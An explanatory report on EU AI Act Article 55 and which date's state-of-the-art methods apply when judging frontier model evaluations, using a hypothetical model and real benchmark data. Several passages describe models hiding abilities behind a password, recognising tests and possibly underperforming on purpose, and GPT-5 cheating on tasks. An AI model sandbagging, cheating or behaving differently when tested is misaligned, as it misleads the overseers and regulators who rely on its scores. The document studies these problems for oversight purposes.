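# Which date's methods count when a frontier AI model evaluation is judged against the "state of the art"

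## What an evaluation duty requires and the dates at which it could be judged

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Developers run these tests to learn, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The European Union now requires developers of the most capable models to run them using methods that reflect the "state of the art", a legal standard that refers to the most advanced methods available. Those methods change within months, but a model may stay on the market for years. A regulator or court may review its evaluation even later, when better tests make the original seem inadequate. Whether the evaluation was good enough then depends partly on the reference date, which is the date whose methods or knowledge the regulator or court applies. The clauses that impose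 the duty rarely specify this date.

### Frontier models and how developers test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The nearest category in EU law is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. It defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. That definition already depends on a date, because the most advanced models change from year to year. In practice, regulators use a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold at more than 10^25 floating-point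 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it.

The duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means the model's first release in the EU.

Evaluations take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. A human uplift study compares how well people carry out a task with and without the model's help. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the voluntary rulebook that the EU published in July 2025, lists all of these and others, such as simulations. Providers who follow the Code compare the results with risk tiers, which are levels of capability they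 must define beforehand. CSET points out that fixing the tiers early stops a provider from accepting more risk when a release is at stake. The methods that produce the scores are not fixed in the same way. A provider can leave its tiers unchanged and still find that a model reaches a higher one, because somebody has found a better way to measure capability.

Much of that improvement comes from elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. Testers may write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, allow it more computing time, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on the task). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, presents elicitation as the way to avoid underestimating what models can do. Without elicitation, a low score could mean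 either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

*The Elicitation Game*, a paper on how well such techniques work, notes numerous cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The researchers trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it by other means. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the ability, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, did not. A tester with only steering available would have underestimated these models. The result shows that a score depends on the method as well as the model, though it does not show how often ordinary models hide abilities of this kind, because these models were built for the experiment.

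### The wording of the duty

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

The sentence gives no date, and "reflecting" has no tense that would indicate one. It could require the tools to reflect the state of the art when the provider chooses them, when it runs them, when it releases the model, or for as long as anyone uses the model. By contrast, point (c) of the same paragraph requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The word "standardised" adds a difficulty, because protocols take time to become standard and are therefore likely to trail the newest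 research.

Paragraph 2 of the article lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under the Code's own objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

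Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art", which the Act leaves undefined, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". They define best practice as whatever providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks "at any given point in time". Best practice therefore changes when providers as a group change their minds, and the state of the art changes with it because it must go beyond best practice. The definitions do not specify which point in time an assessor should use.

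The same is true of the Code's more concrete demands. Signatories must use "at least" state-of-the-art elicitation, and at a minimum they must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Those people's skills improve, so a provider that matched them in December may no longer match them in June. The Code allows less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk, which matters mostly for models well below any dangerous level of capability.

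German law places the state of the art on a three-step scale, which goes back to the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a ruling about a nuclear reactor. The lowest step, the generally accepted rules of technology, covers methods that most practitioners accept and that have been proven in practice. The state of the art is the middle step and does not need general acceptance. The highest step, the state of science and technology, includes the latest scientific knowledge, even if it cannot yet be put to use. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, argues that the scale also suits EU law on IT security, and BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, sorts EU and Swiss clauses into the same three types.

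It is unclear where the Code's standard falls on this scale. According to Schmitz, a measure starts as scientific knowledge, usually becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and drops to a generally accepted rule as it spreads. The Code's phrase "forefront of relevant research" sounds closer to scientific knowledge, the top step, than to state of the art, the middle one. If a university group describes an elicitation technique in a new paper, the technique might count at once on a literal reading of the Code, but on the German scale it might not count until testers could readily use it. So even with a reference date fixed, an assessor still has to decide when a new method starts to count. Germany's federal IT security office, the BSI, advises that one can determine the state of the art for a certain point in time, for example from existing standards or from solutions that have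 worked in practice, but cannot describe it conclusively for all cases.

### Methods, knowledge and law

Discussions of timing tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

*Which date's methods count?* This question is about the quality of the test, specifically which month's standards to use when judging whether the provider's benchmarks, attackers and elicitation were good enough.

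*Which date's knowledge of the risk counts?* This question concerns what the provider could have known about the danger, whether or not a good test for it existed. Everyone may know that models can assist hackers even though nobody can reliably measure how much. Sometimes a suitable test exists, but no one has thought to use it for a particular danger. Product liability law has long considered this kind of knowledge. Schmitz cites the defence that lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge, when the product went into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

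*Which date's law applies?* Rules change while models are in development. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions were to start applying in stages up to August 2027, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. That regulation amended the Act from 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so the evaluation duty in Article 55 did not change. But if European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard for evaluations in 2028, someone judging a 2026 evaluation will have to decide whether the standard is relevant.

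Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a court could apply the law and methods of 2026 and still consider what the provider learned about the danger in 2027.

### An invented model with fixed dates

In a hypothetical case, a provider that has signed the Code develops a frontier model and tests its skill at cyber-attacks, a risk that the Code requires every signatory to assess. The test is scored from 0 to 100%, and the provider has set its danger threshold at 50% in advance. It runs the test in December 2026, using the best elicitation then available to anyone.

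| Date | Event | Score with the best method then available |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Pre-training, the long first phase of training, begins | No finished model to test |
| December 2026 | The provider evaluates the model | 30% |
| January 2027 | The provider releases the model | 30% |
| May 2027 | Researchers publish a better elicitation method | 55% |
| September 2027 | The provider gives the model new tools | 55%, before counting the new tools |
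| November 2027 | An attacker uses the model to cause serious harm | 55%, before counting the new tools |
| 2030 | A regulator or court judges the evaluation | Unknown |

The model does not change between January and May, so the rise from 30% to 55% comes entirely from the method. In September the model's capabilities grow because it gains access to tools. The case does not specify whether the provider tests again after release, since some of the candidate dates would require it to and others would not.

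If the methods of March 2026 count, the provider passes easily, even if it ignored everything that researchers published between March and December. A date this early offers certainty, because the provider can settle its test plan and budget before it spends heavily on training. However, the evaluation may be nine months out of date on the day the provider runs it.

The evaluation passes by the methods of either December 2026 or January 2027, because 30% is below the threshold and no better test was available on either date. If the better method had come out on 10 January, a provider held to December's methods would still pass, but a provider held to the methods available on release day would have to test again or explain why it had not. Samwald and colleagues regard at least 20 business days as appropriate for preparing, running and analysing most evaluations. A strict release-day rule would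 therefore hold every provider to methods that appeared in the last month before release, when there might be too little time to use them, so a workable version would need a grace period.

Later methods remain relevant even under a rule that counts only the methods available at release. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment. The invented model scored 20 points below the line, and the May 2027 method added 25. A provider with a 10-point margin for undiscovered ability would have released the model, while one with a 25-point margin would have held it back. An assessor who accepts the December test as state of the art can still ask whether the margin was wide enough, given what people knew at the time about how quickly elicitation improves.

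If the reference date is May 2027, the January release remains blameless, but the provider may be at fault for leaving the model on the market, unchanged and not retested, after a method existed that put it over the threshold. Six months separate the publication from the harm, which is ample time for another evaluation by the Code's own figure. This rule gives the public the most protection before any harm occurs. It also requires the most work from providers, who would have to follow the research literature and retest every model they still offer, sometimes because of methods that turn out to be no better than the old ones.

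Choosing September 2027 ties the duty to the provider's own decision to add the tools. Before adding them, the provider would have to evaluate the model again with that month's methods, and it would find a score of at least 55%. This duty is easier to administer than one that any new paper can trigger, but it doesn't require a new evaluation of a model that is never updated. Without the new tools, the 30% score from December 2026 would have stood indefinitely, however much elicitation had improved.

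The date of the harm gives the same score as September because no newer method has appeared by November. But this date is much harder for the provider to plan around, since nobody knows beforehand when harm will occur. The only safe course is to keep the evaluation continuously up to date. In effect, the provider has the same continuing duty as under the May 2027 rule, except that no one checks the evaluation until harm has occurred.

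If the methods of 2030 count, the provider may fail for not having run a test that nobody had yet invented, and the verdict would depend on how fast research moved after the events. A regulator with access to a stored copy of the model could still use those methods in 2030 to establish what it was able to do in November 2027. The result would be evidence about the model, but it would not settle what the provider should have found out. Records should at least be available for that purpose, since the Code obliges signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for ten years or more after release, in this case until January 2037.

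## How much the result of an evaluation depends on when its method was made

The hypothetical model's score rose from 30% to 55% in five months, although the model had not changed. Real models' scores have jumped by that much and more, sometimes within weeks. Such a jump can come from better elicitation, more computing time per task, new tools, a different set of tasks, or a new way to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. The cause matters for the choice of reference date because a provider could have foreseen some of these jumps at release but not others.

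### Gains without retraining

Researchers have known for some years that better techniques can draw more ability out of a finished model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that people apply after the initial training, such as better prompts, web browsing, or software that picks the best of several answers. Because different techniques help with different tasks, they compared them by estimating how much computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement. For most techniques the estimate was more than five times as much as the original training used, and for some it was more than twenty times. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The estimates came from a review of other people's results, without new experiments.

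Since then, several groups have each tested a model in two ways and published both scores. An early example compared two amounts of compute on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to an announcement by the test's creator, François Chollet (reproduced in Willison 2024).

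Later cases come mostly from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of simple grid games whose rules and goal a model has to work out by playing. The score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number a first-time human player needs. To play, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can see.

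OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff, reports that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. With one setting turned on to keep the reasoning and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as much text. The gain of 25 points is the same as in the invented case, and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) did not change.

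Other people got much higher scores from the same model in the same month. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema. A model using Schema writes the rules of each game as a computer program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games. This score is slightly inflated because the team used a higher reasoning setting to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, but the replays do not explain a rise of 82 points. Claude Opus 5 went from 30% to 100% when Nvidia researchers gave it a harness that manages its memory, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch article.

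By September ARC Prize was itself publishing two scores. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by Greg Kamradt, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. Kamradt also varied the reasoning effort, meaning how much the model thinks before it acts. The score on the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, while the score on the adapter stayed above 98% at all of those levels. A tester who had used the standard harness at medium effort would therefore have reported 38.6% for a model capable of 99.9%. That tester would not have saved money either, since the medium run cost $48,090 and the best adapter run cost $18,817.

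The gap persisted in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% with the adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

All of this evidence comes from puzzles. A new harness may affect skill at cyber-attacks or biology less than it affects skill at puzzles, or more. A test that requires long sequences of dependent moves is probably unusually sensitive to what the model can remember, but cyber-attacks also require such sequences.

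### Longer tests and corrected ones

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

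p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The measure works only while the tasks are hard enough. METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February that most tasks in its first suite took people eight hours or less, and by then it had moved to a larger suite. Soon that suite also had too few hard tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and called the benchmark nearly saturated. If a provider had set its danger threshold at ten hours, it could not have determined from this test whether the model was above or below it. In May METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion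 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR also found that its own software had mistakenly applied a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. This overstated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, without any changes to the models or new tests.

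METR (2026) also checked how much its other choices mattered. About 15% of the tasks were public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of optimisation tasks at which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. In another check, METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's results strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could drop more steeply.

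Outsiders have reworked the same measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for them. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, the horizons rose by 28–47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend across models is thus much more robust than the figure for any one model. This is awkward for providers under the EU Code of Practice, who have to compare one model's result with a fixed tier.

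A later evaluation method can make a model look more capable or less capable. METR's newest update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, well past the point where the previous suite became unreliable. The open-ended tasks exposed weaknesses that the earlier suite could not show. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

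### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model is supposed to show how it will behave in use. That inference fails if the model can tell a test from real use, for example because the files are too tidy or the request resembles a known benchmark. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, making a dangerous ability look weaker than it is, or behave better than it would with real users. In *The Elicitation Game*, the researchers had hidden the ability themselves, but someone testing an ordinary frontier model doesn't know whether anything is hidden.

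One way to check a score is to read the reasoning that the model writes down as it works. METR did this with GPT-5 before its release in 2025, using another AI system to read the reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating. Deliberate underperformance would make a score lower than the model's true ability, while cheating gives the model credit for tasks it did not really solve. METR now has people review suspicious runs and correct their scores before it publishes a horizon.

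It is much less clear how much evaluation awareness distorts scores than how much a harness does. METR's conclusion about GPT-5 was a judgment of likelihood, and there is no pair of figures for evaluation awareness comparable to the 13.3% and 38.3% for the harness. METR's check also depends on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting what it is doing.

Better detection, unlike better elicitation, can work on old records. If the provider of the invented model keeps full transcripts of its December 2026 test, a regulator in 2030 could use a better monitor to check them without running the model again. If the monitor found signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, the 30% score would be weak evidence of safety, even though nobody had a better score to replace it.

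### Three sources of a changed score

A score can change because the model changed, the method improved, or the first test contained an error. The clearest way to find the cause is to hold everything else fixed. OpenAI's staff kept the same model and games but changed two settings, so the 25-point change came from the method. The 20% change METR found came from an error, because METR corrected the calculation while keeping the same model and recorded attempts. Zeng and colleagues record that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% to 7.78% between March and July 2026. The main difference in that case was the newer models.

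Headlines tend to credit a single cause. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is right that the harness explains the distance between 62.7% and 99.9%. But the provider adapter does much the same as the two settings that OpenAI had switched on in July, and with those settings GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%. Most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must therefore come from the model. (The two runs used different sets of games, but the set that Astra played had been the harder one for Sol.)

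It is often impossible to separate the effect of a changed model from the effect of a better method. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The system combined a new way of dividing up the work, compression that fitted a large model onto modest hardware, and, in some submissions, weights with extra training. Frieder concludes that no single component was responsible for the scores. Fine-tuning raises the same problem in safety tests. It alters the weights, so the model has literally changed, yet testers use it to find out what the original model could do after a little extra work. Added tools can also count as a change to the model or to the method. When the provider of the invented model adds tools in September 2027, every user gets a more capable product, and it is reasonable to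 say that the model changed. If an attacker connects the same tools to the January version, the model is still the one the provider released, and a good test in December would have included something similar.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness plain so that all models would play under the same conditions. That choice is defensible for comparing models, but 13.3% was far too low as a measure of the most GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Chollet, in a reply to OpenAI that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that are open to all users but rules out harnesses made specially for the benchmark. That rule suits a contest but would be a poor one for testing dangerous abilities, because an attacker is free to build a harness for one particular attack.

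### What a provider could have known at release

The provider could have made some of these improvements from the start. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. If a provider left such settings out of a safety test, the test would fall short even by the methods available at the time. A provider can also check the effect of computing time from the start, by running a test at several levels of effort and seeing whether the score is still rising at the highest one.

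Other developers' published practice also helps show which methods were available. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' documentation with the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. It found reports of methods such as repeated attempts, tools and custom harnesses for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no mention of any such methods for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. A provider in the second group could hardly claim in December 2026 that it could not have known about these methods.

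Other developers could not have been expected to test with a specific new method such as Schema before Zeng and colleagues published it. A judge who has seen Schema work may find the idea more obvious than it was, an effect that psychologists have measured in experiments on hindsight. But a provider could have known that some such method was likely. Davidson and colleagues had documented large gains from cheap techniques in 2023, and the ARC-AGI-3 results of July 2026 showed how large those gains could be. In December 2026, the provider of the hypothetical model therefore had reason to doubt that its 20-point margin was enough, even if it had no idea what the better method would be.

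Errors need different treatment. A miscalculation is wrong by the standards of every date, so correcting one does not hold the provider to later methods. The question is whether reasonable checking would have found the error, and METR's case suggests that such errors can be hard to find. METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so outsiders could have spotted the penalty, but METR had been reporting horizons for about a year before it fixed the mistake. The test's weakness at its upper end was much easier to see, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was public within weeks of the model's release.

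### How long a method stays current

A few cases have dates at both ends.

| Method | Introduced | What overtook it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first task suite | March 2025 | A larger suite, early 2026 | About 10 months |
| METR's second task suite | Early 2026 | Notice that results above 16 hours are unreliable, May 2026 | About 3 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness | March 2026 | OpenAI's two settings and Schema, July 2026 | About 4 months |
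| ARC-AGI-2 as a test that no team had passed | March 2025 | Four teams above the 85% pass mark, December 2026 | About 20 months |

The middle of this range is about seven months, but this is a weak estimate. It rests on four cases from two organisations, and "overtaken" means something different in almost every row. The table includes only methods that were overtaken, which makes the typical life of a method look shorter than it is. Developers may also have better methods in private long before anyone publishes them, which would make the typical life look longer than it is. None of the four tests was built to measure a specific danger such as help with biological weapons, where fewer people work on elicitation and progress may be slower.

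For tests with an upper limit, the pace of the models gives a second estimate. Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If a suite can measure horizons up to C hours and the best model stands at h hours, the suite will last roughly

3.6 × log₂(C/h) months.

For METR's second suite and Opus 4.6, C is 16 hours and h is 12, so the answer is about six weeks. METR posted its notice eleven weeks after adding that model. Doubling the upper limit adds only another 3.6 months, and it is expensive. To have two skilled people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work.

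By either estimate, the five-month gap between the invented model's test and the better method is not unusual. If each method is replaced by a better one after seven months, about five would be replaced during a model's three years on the market, so the Code's trigger for improved methods could apply to that model several times.

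## What the EU AI Act says about timing

Test methods can go out of date within months, but Article 55 of the AI Act does not say which date's methods a provider must use. Other parts of the Act refer to time, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets them. Based on these provisions and guidelines, the reference date could be the day the model is released, the day the provider runs each evaluation, or every day the model remains available.

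### References to time in the Act

Article 55(1) imposes four duties, and only the one on model evaluation mentions the state of the art. Point (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use, which covers the model's whole life. The evaluation duty specifies no comparable period. Assessment is also broader than evaluation, since a provider can reassess a risk by reading new research or incident reports, without running a test.

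Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, impose no duties themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, calls for evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The words "in particular" imply that evaluation before release is the most important but not the only evaluation required. A separate sentence says providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle.

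The word "first" also appears in the Act's definition of placing on the market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the whole Act. A provider can therefore place a model on the market only once, so a rule tied to that event would never produce a date later than January 2027 for the invented model.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the model is on the market, so the Act did not yet govern the test that the provider of the invented model ran in December 2026. Yet recital 114 calls for evaluations before release, and Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission of a powerful model before training has finished. These provisions are consistent if the evaluation duty begins on release and the provider must have an adequate evaluation ready by then.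 On that view, the provider could not breach Article 55 before January 2027.

Under *Recital 115*, if a model causes a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", the provider must keep track of the incident and report it, along with possible corrective measures. The wording implies that serious harm can occur even when a provider has tried to prevent it, so the attack of November 2027 would not in itself prove that the December test was inadequate.

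### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges. But the Commission will use the guidelines to enforce these obligations, so a provider that departs from them should expect a dispute. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, not liability law.

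In paragraphs 22 to 24, the Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly, because developers compress models, merge them and train new ones on the output of old ones, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. Other rules apply when a different company modifies the model. The invented model's lifecycle therefore began in March 2026, and the version with new tools in September 2027 is still the same model.

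Under this broad view, an update doesn't count as a new placing on the market, so it doesn't reset the release date. The provider's duties also apply to every version of the model, so the provider can't escape them by calling an update a new model.

The Commission expects providers to assess risk under Article 55(1) continuously, but this can include periodic work. A provider may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions", as long as the combination is effective, adequate and proportionate to the risk. Releasing a model is clearly a key decision, and giving it new tools probably is too. The Commission's guidelines do not specify how recent the methods used in the thorough measures must be, or whether a new paper from an outside group is reason enough to carry out such measures.

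The Commission did choose a date for deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The category depends on what the most advanced models can do, and in paragraph 38 the Commission expects that level to change over time and rejects any fixed one. A provider whose model used more computation than the threshold may still argue that the model does not reach that level. Under paragraph 39, the Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification", which is when the provider reports that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

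The state of the art could work in the same way, with the standard rising over time and the assessor judging each evaluation by the standard of one date. The comparison is imperfect because classification is a single decision, while risk assessment is ongoing. But a provider that successfully argues against classification must notify the Commission again if the facts behind its argument change substantially.

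As the level rises, an old model might eventually fall out of the category. If the Commission designated the model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment six months later. But the guidelines describe no automatic exit, so the duties for the invented model would probably continue even after newer models far surpassed it.

### Models released before August 2025

Many frontier models were already on the market when the evaluation duty began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 111(3) gives their providers until 2 August 2027 to take the necessary steps to comply. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission simply says that the Act will apply to these models from that date.

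According to paragraph 109 of the guidelines, the extra time covers an older model throughout its lifecycle. Given the broad view of what a model is, a provider could release one in June 2025, keep updating it, and have until August 2027 to comply for every version. Article 111(2) is stricter about high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some systems used in law enforcement and border control. A system on the market before the rules applied loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. Article 111(3) has no such condition, but its extra time ends on the same day for everyone.

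Under the Commission's guidelines, providers of older models need not retrain a model or make it unlearn data where this is impossible for actions already taken, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. These obstacles would not prevent a provider from testing a finished model, and the guidelines contain no exception for evaluations.

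Tying the reference date to a model's release creates a problem for older models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If the methods of that date counted, OpenAI could satisfy Article 55 in August 2027 with tests from more than a year before the Act entered into force. Article 111(3) refers to the same obligations that apply to every other model, which weighs against treating older models as a special case.

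Providers of models released after 2 August 2025 had to comply immediately, although the Commission could not enforce the rules for another year. The Commission invited providers who expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration to companies that had never released such a model (paragraphs 112 to 115). It also plans to take into account that external evaluators are still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent at first. This suggests that the Commission will judge an evaluation partly by what evaluators could offer at the time. The allowance has no end date, but providers will find it harder to rely on as the field matures.

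### Three possible reference dates

The three readings lead to different results for the invented model.

| | Release reading | Test-date reading | Continuous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that count for the first evaluation | January 2027 | December 2026 | Those of every month the model is available |
| Effect of the better method of May 2027 | None | It counts in any later test | The provider must test again |
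| Methods that count if the provider tests the new tools in September 2027 | January 2027 | September 2027 | September 2027, then those of later months |

The wording favours the test-date reading. In Article 55(1)(a), "reflecting the state of the art" describes the protocols and tools a provider uses to perform an evaluation, so the natural date is the day it performs the evaluation. Article 53 explicitly requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date, and Article 56 calls for codes of practice that keep it current as markets and technology develop. The evaluation duty has no such phrase, which counts against the continuous reading. The documentation includes evaluation results, which could support the continuous reading, but a provider can keep an accurate record of its results without producing new ones.

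Article 2(8) gives the release reading its best support. If the duty applies only from release, it makes sense to ask whether the evaluation was good enough on that day. This reasoning works well for the first evaluation but badly for later ones. A provider that tests new tools in September 2027 can hardly claim to use state-of-the-art methods if its methods are eight months old and known to miss nearly half of what the model can do.

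The purpose of the rules supports using later dates. According to *Recital 110*, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise throughout its lifecycle. The release reading would leave the 30% score in place for years, even though anyone who had read the May 2027 paper would know the true figure was at least 55%. The continuous reading gives the most protection, if companies can keep up with it.

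Under the test-date reading alone, a provider could avoid newer standards by never testing again. Article 55(1)(b) largely prevents this by imposing a continuous duty to assess risks. A provider that ignored the May paper would breach that duty, and if it tested again, it would have to use the methods available at the date of the new test. A provider could also test early and release the model a year later. The guidelines address this by calling for thorough measures before key decisions.

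Legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to tell what a law requires of them, favours the release reading. It uses one date, which the Act defines and everyone can look up. The test-date reading is almost as clear, since the date of each test is in the provider's records. Under the continuous reading, the duty would change on a day that nobody announces. That could be when researchers publish a method, when others reproduce their results, or when most providers have adopted it. Experts may not even agree that a method is valid, as the dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize over harnesses showed.

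Article 55 makes this harder by omitting the words "generally acknowledged", which Article 25 puts before "state of the art" in its rules for companies that supply parts of high-risk systems. A method takes time to become generally acknowledged, so those words would give providers a grace period. Without them, providers might be faulted for not using a new method almost as soon as it appears.

Proportionality, which requires burdens to be no heavier than their aim justifies, also limits the continuous reading. If five new methods appeared in three years and each evaluation took 20 business days, the provider would spend 100 business days retesting one model for one risk. That may be reasonable for the invented model, which scored 20 points below a dangerous level, but it would be hard to justify for a model that scored 2%. A sensible rule would therefore make retesting depend on how close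 the last result came to the dangerous level and how much the new method is likely to add.

The remaining test is the rule against punishing people for conduct that was lawful at the time, which Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out for criminal offences. The AI Act does not settle whether its fines are close enough to criminal penalties for the rule to apply in full. If the rule does apply in full, no reading could allow the Commission to fine the provider for a December 2026 test that fell short of the methods of May 2027. The continuous reading can still respect the rule, as long as the Commission punishes only what the provider did or failed to do after May. Even then, the provider must have been able to foresee that the new method would oblige it to act.

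On balance, the test-date reading fits the Act best. Under that reading, the continuous duty to assess risks determines when another test is due. The guidelines are compatible with it but do not rule out the continuous reading, because the Commission has not explained how quickly a provider must respond to a better method.

### A duty to test again and a fault in the first test

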